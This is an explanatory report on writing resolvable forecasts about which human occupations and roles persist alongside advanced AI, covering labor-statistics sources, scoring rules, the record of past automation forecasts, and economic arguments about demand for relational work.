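# Designing resolvable forecasts about which human roles persist alongside advanced AI

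## What makes a forecast about work resolvable

No data could settle the common prediction that "judgment and relationships will stay valuable" in an economy with advanced AI, because in its usual form it has no date, quantity, list of roles or comparison. It may still turn out to be right that machines take over analysis and paperwork while employers and customers keep paying for people who decide well or whom others trust.

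A forecast that human roles will persist alongside advanced AI is hard to resolve if it doesn't specify the occupations, the measure, and the date. Suppose that between 2025 and 2035 the number of nurses in the United States falls by a tenth, while the pay of those who remain rises by a fifth. A supporter of the forecast can cite the higher pay, and a skeptic can cite the lost jobs. If average pay across the economy rises by a third over the same period, nurses earn more in dollars but fall behind other workers, and the forecast doesn't specify which comparison counts. It also doesn't specify which occupations count, so a supporter can turn from nurses to therapists or judges. If all of these occupations have done badly by 2035, the supporter can still say that the forecast will come true by 2045.

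A resolvable forecast has a date, a measured quantity and a named source, so that people who disagree about AI would still agree on the outcome. (To "resolve" a question means to settle it.) Metaculus, an online platform that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, recommends the Clairvoyance Test, a check named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask the question's author to imagine handing it to someone who can see the future, and to consider whether that person could say definitively if the criteria came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because even a clairvoyant would first have to ask what "decline" means. The guidelines suggest asking a group of narrower questions instead, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's yearly ranking of economies before 2050.

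### The parts of a resolvable question

A draft that nearly passes the test might read: "By what percentage will the number of registered nurses employed in the United States change between May 2025 and May 2035, according to the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS)?" OEWS is the government's yearly survey of employers. The draft has a quantity (the percentage change in jobs), a population, a base year, a date and a source, but it lacks a fallback, a rule for what happens if the source fails.

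A question about pay has to name the statistic and the month it describes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the median annual wage of registered nurses as $93,600 in May 2024, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives their mean annual wage as $101,420 in May 2025. The second figure is 8 percent higher, but that difference combines any change in pay with the gap between a median and a mean. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* page also shows the same $93,600 under the label "2025 wage data". For questions that run ten years or more, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* states a preference for amounts adjusted for inflation.

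The population must be defined just as carefully. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, or as selling something "regularly", and an arbiter had to decide. The nurse question avoids this problem by defining its population as whoever the government's employer survey places under occupation code 29-1141.

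A base year supplies the comparison that the opening sentence lacks, and fixing it in advance stops anyone from later choosing a favorable one. The end date needs care because a statistic describes one month but is published later. The Bureau usually publishes OEWS in late March or early April of the following year. The May 2025 figures came out on May 15, 2026, after a lapse in federal funding the previous autumn slowed collection and processing. A rule that accepted only figures "published by April 30" would have failed this year. A question about May 2035 will have no answer before the spring of 2036.

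When a question names a source, it may resolve on what the source reports rather than on what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Question writers can guard against this by stating whether they want the source's figure or the true value; if they don't, Metaculus assumes the true value. For jobs by occupation, there is no better count than the published estimate, so it makes sense to forecast that estimate and to say so in the question.

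Sources also sometimes fail to produce the data a question needs. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert forecaster check 100 questions written by AI agents. Three deserved to be annulled, or closed without an answer. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figure needed for the other two. On Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 8 percent have historically been annulled. The 100 questions ran for less than three months each, and much more can go wrong over a decade. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review of the monthly jobs report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), already treats falling response rates as a risk to data quality. A question can name a fallback, such as a second survey, in one sentence.

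### Yes-or-no questions, distributions and scores

A threshold turns a quantity into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will OEWS show at least 3.4 million registered nurses in May 2035?", which the forecaster answers with a probability. The figure for May 2025 was roughly the same. Such questions are easy to read, but their usefulness depends heavily on the threshold. If it were one million, nearly everyone would answer 99 percent, and nobody would learn anything from the forecasts.

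The alternative is to forecast a distribution, which spreads probability over all the values the quantity could take. Two forecasters could both give 60 percent to the nurse question, even if one expects a figure between 3.2 and 3.7 million and the other thinks anything from 1.5 to 5 million is possible. Only their distributions would show that the second forecaster takes a collapse seriously. Such unlikely extremes are much of what people want to know about when they consider claims about advanced AI, so the question's range must not exclude them. Metaculus tells question authors to leave the ends of a range open if there is even a small chance that the value will fall outside it.

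Forecasters receive scores because a probability is rarely just right or wrong. Someone who gave a 60 percent chance that nurse employment would rise may have judged the evidence well even if it fell. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, and scores over many questions distinguish good forecasters from poor ones. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question has only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a sound 70 percent forecast from an unsound 60 percent one.

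The scoring formula also has to give forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a formula that doesn't. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. The honest forecast is about 17 percent, which scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.80. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the same probability, corrects this. Under it, the honest forecast averages −0.45 and the 5 percent forecast averages −0.54.

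Rules with this property are called proper, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace them to weather forecasting. The oldest is the Brier score of 1950, a penalty of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A little algebra shows why it works. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$ expects a penalty of

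$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. For a forecast that gives a distribution, such as one for nurse employment, the continuous ranked probability score applies the Brier score at every possible threshold, treating each as a yes-or-no question, and adds up the results.

### Occupation, role and task

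So far the nurse question has only counted nurses, which does not measure judgment or relationships. To separate these levels, we can distinguish an occupation, which is a category in official statistics, from a role, which is what a person is employed to do, and a task, which is one activity within a role.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2020* defines registered nurses by their tasks, which include assessing patients' health problems, developing care plans, maintaining medical records and administering care. The same occupation code covers roles as different as a night nurse on a surgical ward and a school nurse. About 1.9 million registered nurses, or 56 percent, work in general hospitals, some 198,000 work in home health care, and others work in doctors' offices, clinics and schools.

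A change at one level may not show up at another. If software takes over medical records, nurses lose a task, but the number of nurses may not change. The role of school nurse could disappear while growth in home care keeps the occupation's total rising. Conversely, hospitals might hand assessment and care planning to AI and hire people to sit with patients, explain and reassure. The relational part of nursing would survive, but the statistics might count those people under another occupation, because the government classifies workers by their duties and not their job titles. Nursing could then shrink as an occupation in the case that the opening sentence predicts. Judgment and relationships belong to tasks and roles, while the best public data count occupations, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty in what follows.

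### What the public sources record

This report refers repeatedly to four US sources. OEWS is a survey of employers, and the Current Population Survey (CPS) is a survey of households. Both rely on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), a list of occupations. O*NET is a government database that describes what each occupation involves.

| Source | What it records | How often | Whom or what it leaves out |
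|---|---|---|---|
| OEWS | Jobs and wages in about 830 occupations | Yearly, for May | The self-employed, household workers, unpaid family workers, most of farming, the armed forces |
| CPS | Who has work, in which occupation, for what hours and pay | Monthly | Under-16s, active-duty military, residents of prisons and long-term care facilities |
| SOC | Definitions of 867 detailed occupations | Revised at long intervals, most recently in 2018 | Counts nobody; new kinds of work wait for a revision to get their own category |
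| O*NET | Tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation | New versions every year, each refreshing only some occupations | Counts nobody; blurs differences between workplaces |

OEWS is large enough to cover detailed occupations, drawing on about 1.1 million workplaces surveyed in six rounds over three years. Because the estimates combine three years of data, a sudden change shows up only gradually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* discourages using the survey to follow trends, a problem that the resolution rules have to handle. According to the same page, the SOC classifies a worker whose duties span two occupations in the one that demands more skill or, if skill is equal, the one that takes more of the worker's time. Work that fits no definition goes into a residual "all other" category. Data scientists, for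 instance, have separate OEWS figures only from May 2021. If AI creates new human roles, they will probably spend their first years in those residual categories, so forecasts about named occupations would miss them.

The CPS fills some of the gaps. It samples 60,000 eligible households each month and covers the self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*. It also includes people who work in private households and counts each person once, however many jobs they hold, according to the Bureau's *Employment Situation Technical Note*. A nanny paid directly by a family and a piano teacher working alone both do the kind of work people have in mind when they speak of relationships, and neither appears in OEWS. But the CPS is much smaller than OEWS. Even for national unemployment, the margin of error on a monthly change is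 about 425,000 people when the rate is near 6 percent, and estimates for a single occupation rest on far fewer responses.

O*NET describes the typical job and doesn't count how many people do it, which limits its use for claims about judgment, even though it comes closest to the level of tasks. Its wage figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so it cannot serve as an independent fallback for questions about pay.

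### Why ten-year forecasts, and why now

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on effects, a system could pass every test of skill and still not qualify if firms were slow to adopt it or laws blocked its use.

By that standard, the change had hardly begun in 2026. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* puts the share of US workers who used AI daily in May 2026 at 15 percent. AI can already do more than people use it for, and the study by Bosse and colleagues gives an example from forecasting itself. Resolving a forecasting question takes some judgment, and a careful person needed 13 minutes per question on average. In January 2026 a group of AI agents resolved 1,499 such questions with about 95 percent accuracy, based on an expert's check of a sample. Stronger models have been released since.

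Short forecasts would miss most of what people disagree about. The median forecast on the Hub, whose occupation questions resolve from OEWS, puts total US employment 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027 and 4 percent below it in 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3 percent over the decade. In 2027 the two forecasts will look nearly alike. The choices that depend on the answer also have long-term consequences. A student who begins a nursing degree this year may still be working in the 2060s. The questions have to be written before the effects appear, because otherwise they wouldn't test foresight.

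Turning the opening sentence into forecasts of this kind takes nine steps:

1. Learn from how past forecasts of occupations turned out.
2. Split "judgment and relationships will stay valuable" into separate claims.
3. Decide in advance which roles count.
4. Choose measures of jobs, pay and spending.
5. Find measures of the tasks that people still do.
6. Write resolution rules that survive changes in the statistics.
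7. Separate the effect of AI from other causes.
8. Build a set of questions and score it over a decade.
9. Watch the data that would show large effects of AI first.

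## How past forecasts of occupations turned out

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computerization. It is the best-known forecast about automation, and thirteen years later people still disagree about whether it came true. Coelli and Borland (2019) traced most of the headlines about robots taking nearly half of all jobs to this one study.

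### What the 47 percent measured

With advice from machine-learning experts, Frey and Osborne used O*NET's descriptions to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on these labels and O*NET's scores for those occupations on attributes such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity. The model, a Gaussian process classifier, estimates the label of a new occupation from the labelled occupations that most resemble it. They used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable.

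Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high-risk, and they held 47 percent of US jobs. Each probability estimates how likely it is that "automatable" is the right label for an occupation, not how likely a worker is to lose a job, so 47 percent is not the expected share of jobs lost. The total also depends heavily on the cutoff, because an occupation at 0.71 adds all of its jobs and one at 0.69 adds none.

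Seventy labels are a thin basis for 702 estimates, and the model's estimates sometimes contradicted its training labels. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* lists several cases. The study labeled restaurant servers safe, but its model gave them a 94 percent probability of automation. It labeled surveyors and judicial law clerks automatable, but the model gave them probabilities of 38 and 41 percent. The study therefore gives opposite answers about restaurant serving, which is relevant to relational work because some customers may care that a person serves them.

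Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes the occupations at the low-risk end of the ranking as tending to need social perceptiveness, care for others, originality, negotiation and persuasion. These are close to what people now mean by judgment and relationships. The ranking can't count as evidence that such work will last, because the labels used to produce it already reflected that belief.

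### Why nobody can settle it

Frey and Osborne gave their forecast a horizon of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", as quoted in Michael Handel's *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*. Readers have supplied their own deadlines. Coelli and Borland took it to be about ten years, which would have ended around 2023. Handel, who studied the question at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, uses 2010 to 2030. In *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), ITIF, a Washington think tank, thought the predictions had failed so far, but its author hoped they would be "more right in the next 11 years", which allows until 2033.

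The quantity being forecast is just as unclear. "At risk" could refer to what machines can do or to how many people have work. Suppose that by 2033 software can do everything a bookkeeper does, but firms employ as many bookkeepers as before. Frey and Osborne would then be right about bookkeepers on the technical reading and wrong on the employment reading. Even the technical reading can't be tested, because they didn't specify how well the machine must do the work, at what price, or who decides. They were careful to write of susceptibility, and others deserve much of the blame for turning that into job loss. But in their abstract they also promise to examine the expected effects on the labor market, so the employment reading was not unreasonable.

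### Comparing the predictions with employment

For a 2022 BLS article, Handel collected 27 occupations that well-known writing on automation had used as examples of vulnerable work, including truck drivers, cashiers, lawyers and interpreters. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all occupations. BLS had projected growth of 7.8 percent for the group.

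He also calculated how unusual the feared losses would be. An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in twenty years, which is close to the 47 percent figure if that figure is read as job loss. Only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and they had held 9 percent of all jobs.

Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, extends the comparison to 2010–2023 and again finds that BLS's projections of gradual change fit the data much better than mass job loss does. This is good evidence against the shorter deadlines, but it provides little evidence about the effects of current AI because the data stop about a year after ChatGPT's release.

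The close match for the 27 occupations also conceals a lot. BLS missed by 0.3 percentage points on the group as a whole, but on single occupations it missed by about 15 points on average, and the errors cancelled out. Some examples from Handel's data, in percent:

| Occupation | Growth 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30.4 | −2.9 | −41.3 |
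| Telemarketers | −36.6 | −11.1 | −50.9 |
| Reporters and news analysts | −19.6 | −6.3 | −28.3 |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −35.9 | +8.1 | −20.5 |
| Lawyers | +19.9 | +13.0 | +8.5 |
| Personal financial advisors | +86.9 | +30.1 | +30.4 |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7 | +17.7 | +32.0 |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3 | +22.2 | +49.4 |

So "gradual change" describes the whole economy in those years far better than it describes programmers or telemarketers. Anyone forecasting named occupations has to account for the less gradual changes within single occupations.

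Frey and Osborne's scores do better as a ranking. Atalay sorted the workforce into 100 occupational groups and found that groups with higher scores grew more slowly between 2010 and 2019. The scores accounted for 18.5 percent of the variation in growth. He estimated that a group with an automation probability of zero would have increased its share of the workforce by about 10 percent over the nine years, while a group with a probability of one would have lost about 12 percent of its share. The difference is real, but a group that loses 12 percent of its share is far from disappearing. Much of what the scores predicted was also a trend that was already under way. The scores correlate at 0.79 with a measure of how routine each occupation's tasks are, and employers had been moving away from routine work for decades.

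### The government's record

BLS publishes ten-year projections for every occupation and later checks them, so its record is the longest and best documented available. As Atalay explains, the agency first projects the population, the size of the economy and the share of people in the labor force. From these it estimates each industry's output and the number of workers needed to produce it. It then converts industry jobs into occupational jobs using a large table of each industry's mix of occupations. In 2019, for example, flight attendants held 25.8 percent of the jobs at scheduled airlines. If BLS expected those airlines to employ a tenth more people with the same mix, it would project a tenth more flight attendants there. BLS economists also adjust the mix where they expect technology or business practice to change it.

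BLS assumes full employment in the final year of these projections and assumes that technology will change at about the same pace as in the past. The projections therefore don't account for a recession in that year or a sharp break in the pace of technological change.

A record needs something to compare it with. Since nobody else publishes independent projections for all occupations, BLS uses a naive forecast, which BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* defines as the assumption that every occupation keeps its share of all jobs. If nurses held 2 percent of jobs in 2014, the naive forecast gives them 2 percent in 2024. To score either forecast, BLS takes the actual share $s_i$ of each occupation $i$ in the final year, compares it with the forecast share $\hat{s}_i$, and adds up the gaps:

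$$E=\sum_i \left|s_i-\hat{s}_i\right|.$$

A smaller $E$ is better. For the naive forecast, $\hat{s}_i$ is the share ten years earlier, so its error equals the total change in the mix of jobs over the decade. Half of that error is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to turn the old mix into the new one. Researchers also use this measure to look for early effects of AI.

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 came out in 2026. Here it is beside two earlier rounds, for 2004–14 and 2008–18:

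| | 2004–14 | 2008–18 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected average growth | 13.0% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| Actual average growth | 3.4% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Right about growth or decline | 82% | 78% | 86% |
| Right about which occupations would outgrow the economy | 58% | 52% | not given |
| Error for detailed occupations, BLS | 13.6 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Error for detailed occupations, naive | 15.6 | 15.8 | 21.1 |
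| Occupations where BLS came closer | 439 | 413 | 475 |
| Occupations where the naive forecast came closer | 320 | 324 | 345 |

BLS missed total job growth by a wide margin each time, sometimes projecting too much and sometimes too little. The 2007–09 recession left growth far below the 2004 projections, while the recoveries from that recession and the pandemic pushed growth in the latest decade to twice the projected rate. Forecasting an occupation's share of jobs, rather than the number of people in it, mostly avoids having to forecast the business cycle as well.

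Most occupations grow when the economy does, so the 86 percent for direction should be compared with the score from always predicting growth. Of the 22 major occupational groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so that forecast would have been right for about 82 percent of them. The Cleveland Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, attributes the rise over earlier rounds to a change in how BLS treats occupations whose categories have changed (*Estimating Occupational Employment*, August 2026).

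Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy is harder. BLS was right 58 percent of the time in one round and 52 percent in the next, barely better than a coin toss. This question matters most for a claim that some kinds of work will hold their value better than others.

BLS projections had slightly smaller errors than the naive forecast every time. In 2014–24, their error for detailed occupations was 7 percent smaller. The naive error of 21.1 means that more than a tenth of workers would have had to change occupation to turn the 2014 mix into the 2024 one, and the projections anticipated only a small part of that shift. Some of the shift may come from how BLS matched old categories to new ones.

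Among the 22 major groups, BLS had mixed results on those that involve relational work. Its projection for healthcare practitioners, a group that includes nurses and doctors, came within 0.04 percentage points of the group's final share of jobs, while the naive forecast missed by 0.55. BLS also did better than the naive forecast on personal care and on community and social services. It did worse on teaching and much worse on healthcare support, which includes nursing assistants. BLS had projected that healthcare support's share of jobs would shift by nearly half a percentage point, but it barely changed. A forecaster with detailed data and sensible reasons can therefore do worse than one who assumes no change.

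BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the data for the final year. Forecasting platforms would call that an annulment, and any question that resolves on a single year's data risks one.

### Do projections beat past trends?

Assuming that occupations keep constant shares of employment is a fairly weak baseline. A stronger one assumes that an occupation will keep growing or shrinking at its recent rate, and researchers appear to disagree about whether BLS projections are more accurate than that.

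In their Cleveland Fed study, Kyle Fee and Theresa Dunne compared the growth of 647 occupations in 36 states from 2014 to 2024 with three sets of forecasts: the national BLS projections, projections by state agencies, and each occupation's growth from 2009 to 2014. The correlation with actual growth was 0.23 for the national projections, 0.27 for the state projections, and 0.04 for past growth. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none. The national projections matched the direction of actual growth about 60 percent of the time, and past growth did so about 50 percent of the time.

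None of the three forecasts was accurate. The national projections missed by 28.2 percentage points on average and past trends by 34.7, in a period when the average occupation grew by 8.3 percent. Past trends gave the closest estimate of that average growth, 8.7 percent, but almost no information about which occupations would grow, so matching the average doesn't show skill at forecasting individual occupations.

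Maxim Massenkoff, an economist who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, assessed the government's forecasts less favorably in his 2025 working paper *How predictable is job destruction?* The paper compares forecasts from the 1940s to the 1990s in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the government's career guide, with later employment. The third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57 percent over two decades and the third with the worst outlook by 12 percent, according to *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), a radio episode of The Indicator from Planet Money. But the episode attributes much of this success to existing trends and reports that the handbook "wins out a little bit" in a direct comparison with them.

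In a March 2026 paper on AI and the labor market, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the official forecasts got the direction right but added little beyond a straight-line extension of past trends. The paper cites Massenkoff's study, so it is better to treat the two as one piece of evidence.

Both analyses find that BLS projections predict better than past trends, but they disagree about how much better. Much of the disagreement comes from the level of detail. Atalay used 100 fairly broad national groups, for which the BLS projections explained 25.6 percent of the variation in growth from 2010 to 2019, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. The Cleveland Fed looked at single occupations within single states. At that level, one employer opening or closing can greatly change the number of, say, surveyors in Wyoming, and no projection can predict that. Atalay notes that his results also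 weaken when he uses finer categories.

Small units are especially hard on trends, for a reason that has nothing to do with the economy. Employment estimates come from a survey and contain chance errors. Suppose the 2014 figure for an occupation in one state happens to be too high. Growth from 2009 to 2014 then looks too fast, and growth from 2014 to 2024 looks too slow. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are growth (in logarithms) before and after 2014, and $e$ is the error in the 2014 figure, independent of everything else, then

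$$\operatorname{Cov}(g_1,g_2)=\operatorname{Cov}(g_1^{\text{true}},g_2^{\text{true}})-\operatorname{Var}(e).$$

The larger the error, the more past trends seem to reverse. This hardly affects national projections, because errors in one state barely change them. The Cleveland Fed's trends were also short and started in a recession. Massenkoff looked at national occupations over decades when most changes were slow and long-lasting, which is close to ideal for extrapolating a trend.

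For the 26 of Handel's 27 occupations with complete figures, assuming that growth from 1999 to 2009 would repeat would have missed the next decade's growth by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the BLS projections. Without interpreters, whose numbers had nearly tripled in the earlier decade, both miss by 14 points. Extrapolation was more accurate than BLS for programmers, telemarketers, reporters and ticket agents, whose numbers kept falling. It was much less accurate for financial advisors and loan officers, where a boom ended. The sample is hand-picked and the earlier figures come from a slightly different data series, but the results fit the idea that extrapolation can rival expert projections but fail badly on a few occupations.

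Past trends and the BLS method are weak yardsticks for forecasts about advanced AI because they assume that work will keep changing at roughly its past pace, which is what people dispute. Constant shares and long-run trends will be hard to beat if AI changes work slowly, but forecasters who foresee rapid change will beat them easily if it happens. Either result would be informative, as long as someone records the yardsticks beforehand.

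### Forecasts about a single occupation

Forecasts about one job attract more attention than tables of 800, and they show more plainly how a reasonable idea about technology goes wrong.

In the 1970s people expected a "cashless society". Carey and Kasunic (1982), two BLS economists, checked the agency's projections for 1980 and found that cashiers and bank tellers had gained many more jobs than projected. BLS now ranks bank tellers near the bottom of its list of growth prospects, so the expected decline is arriving about half a century after people began to talk about it. Someone who forecast the decline in 1975 without giving a date could claim to have been right, but a student who acted on that forecast would have avoided the job through decades when it was available.

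Forecasters have also been too optimistic about some occupations. In the 1940s the government acknowledged that telegraph operators faced a long-run decline but said it would "probably not be sharp enough to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs". The hosts of The Indicator count this as a failed forecast, and the occupation did disappear, but whether the layoffs were "heavy" and "prolonged" is open to dispute. A clearer error was BLS's 2010 projection that the number of telemarketers would rise by 7 percent over the decade, when it actually fell by almost half.

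Writers on self-driving vehicles often used truck drivers as an example. In every state the Cleveland Fed examined, the number of heavy truck drivers grew more between 2014 and 2024 than the state had projected, by an average of more than 15 percentage points.

The most quoted forecast of this kind came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. He said in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended in 2026. American hospitals still employ radiologists, and residency programs still take on more than a thousand radiology trainees a year.

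The remark has aged badly as advice, but it is hard to grade as a forecast. Its deadline applies to capability, and "do better than radiologists" doesn't specify a task or a test. Software can match specialists at finding a particular abnormality on a particular kind of scan, but a radiologist also decides which scan to order, compares it with the patient's history and talks to the surgeon. The remark only implies a claim about employment and gives no number. Official statistics would have been little help in grading that claim, because radiologists didn't have their own code in the official classification until its 2018 revision. Before that they were counted in a residual category of physicians, so there is no OEWS count of radiologists for 2016 to serve as a base.

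To get a resolvable forecast, someone could have asked Hinton for the number of practicing radiologists in 2026, according to a medical register or a fallback source, and separately for the share of scans that no human reads. He might well have given sensible answers to both.

### A checklist of faults

The same few faults recur in these cases, and a forecaster can check a draft for each of them before publishing it.

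- Does it have a date and a measure? Having only one of them isn't enough. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a cofounder of Google, predicted that autonomous cars would be widely available within five years, which sets a deadline but leaves "widely" open.
- Does it treat what machines can do as if it were what will happen to jobs? Software that gives financial advice has existed since the early 2000s, and the number of personal financial advisors still rose by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Handel suggests that cheaper advice may have brought in new customers. The same gap appeared with offshoring, where a prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable and, according to Anthropic, most of them were still growing healthily a decade later. Capability, adoption and employment need separate questions.
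- Does it allow for large changes? Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, concludes that BLS often gets the direction right but has understated the total movement between occupations by a factor of two to three. A forecaster who copies the official range will probably inherit that caution, so a distribution should have wide tails.
- Will the category still exist, and mean the same thing, at the end? After the classification changed in 2010, BLS could not compare 81 of its 840 occupations. Heppner reports that the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent where BLS had projected 23 percent. Because data scientists got their own category so late, any such figure depends on which older group one starts from. A fall in programmers may likewise be partly a change of label, since software developers have a separate code.
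- Is there a yardstick, fixed in advance? For a share of jobs, the obvious one is no change. For a number of jobs, it is the growth of the previous ten years or more, at national level. A yes-or-no question about growth needs one too, since "yes" was the right answer for 18 of the 22 major groups in the last decade.

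## Splitting "judgment and relationships will stay valuable" into separate claims

Adding a date and a data source would not make "judgment and relationships will stay valuable" resolvable, because "valuable" can mean several things that don't always change together. People also believe the claim for different reasons. Someone who thinks patients will always want a human nurse expects a different future from someone who thinks hospitals will always need a person to take the blame.

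### Five things "stay valuable" can mean

A forecaster could check whether a kind of work has stayed valuable by looking at any of these:

1. Number of jobs: how many people do the work for a living.
2. Pay per worker: what they earn, compared with the past or with other workers.
3. Total pay: the number of jobs times pay per worker, in dollars or as a share of national income.
4. Share of spending: how much of their budgets buyers devote to the service.
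5. Human performance: whether a person still does the task, whatever happens to the occupation.

Computers took over much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results for employment and pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimated that the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. If hours per worker didn't change, the total pay of accounting clerks fell by about 5 percent and that of inventory clerks rose by about 140 percent. Someone who predicted in 1980 that clerks would stay valuable could now claim to have been right about accounting clerks by citing their pay, and about inventory clerks by citing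 their numbers.

Spending on a service also differs from the pay of the people who provide it, because some of the money goes to buildings, equipment and owners. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, but wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP, according to Philip Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026).

Pay per worker can even rise while total pay shrinks as a share of national income. This share, called the labor share, is now roughly 60 percent in rich countries. Trammell expects it to fall toward zero in the long run if machines can do everything people do and greatly outnumber them. But he notes that wages rise in standard models of that case, because people still gain from trading with the owners of the machines.

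### Buyers who want a human

*After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, by Clara Collier in the magazine Asterisk, describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships will be what is left for people once machines can do everything else. *What will be scarce?*, by Alex Imas, makes the fullest economic argument for this. Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, uses "relational sector" for the part of the economy where buyers are paying partly for a human's involvement.

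Imas starts from the premise that when machines make some goods cheap, buyers spend the money they save on other things. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and less than 2 percent do now, though people eat more than they did then. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

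Imas looks at what rich households buy to see where spending might go next. In 2022 the top fifth of US households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He adds that people want some things because others can't have them. That desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison, and in his experiments with art prints, AI involvement made a work feel less exclusive. He therefore expects spending and jobs to move toward care, teaching, hospitality, therapy and similar work as AI makes goods cheaper. Such work already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States.

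He writes that the labor share may fall, though the relational sector could still be a substantial part of the economy, and that the argument works best in rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift. The argument requires customers as well as willing workers, and there might be too few customers if most of the gains from AI went to a small number of owners. Imas also told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, that speed matters because workers need time to move.

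### Trammell's objection

Trammell accepts that a taste for human services could, in principle, keep the labor share high. He illustrates this with a person whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, $K$, and human services, $L$:

$$u(K,L)=10(1-e^{-K})+(1-e^{-L}).$$

Machine-made goods can give this person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so the taste for human services is mild. Prices follow the satisfaction that the last unit of each brings, which makes the share of spending on human services

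$$\frac{Le^{-L}}{Le^{-L}+10Ke^{-K}}.$$

If $L$ stays at 1, human services account for 9 percent of spending when $K$ is 1, 52 percent when $K$ is 5, and 99 percent when $K$ is 10. The share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing.

He then asks why this hasn't already happened. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years of growth later, people are vastly richer and still spend close to nothing on singers. Trammell's explanation is that inventors kept creating goods, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses could replace. In the formula, this means replacing the fixed ceiling of 10 with a ceiling $N$ that rises as new products appear:

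$$u(K,L)=N(1-e^{-K/N})+(1-e^{-L}).$$

If $N$ grows in step with $K$ and $L$ is still 1, the human share of spending is $1/(1+K)$, which falls from 9 percent when $K$ is 10 to 1 percent when $K$ is 100. AI that can invent products would raise the ceiling faster.

Trammell finds the same pattern in ordinary brands. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today. The company could limit the supply of its own drink, but competitors kept inventing others. He thinks being "made by a human" will protect sellers only a little, about as much as a beloved brand does.

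Time limits spending on human services in another way. Eating a human-cooked dinner uses up an appetite that a better machine-cooked dinner could have satisfied, and an evening spent at the theater can't be spent on something else. Trammell argues that as the alternatives improve, people may decline human services even when they are free, just as few commuters would accept a free ride on a slow horse.

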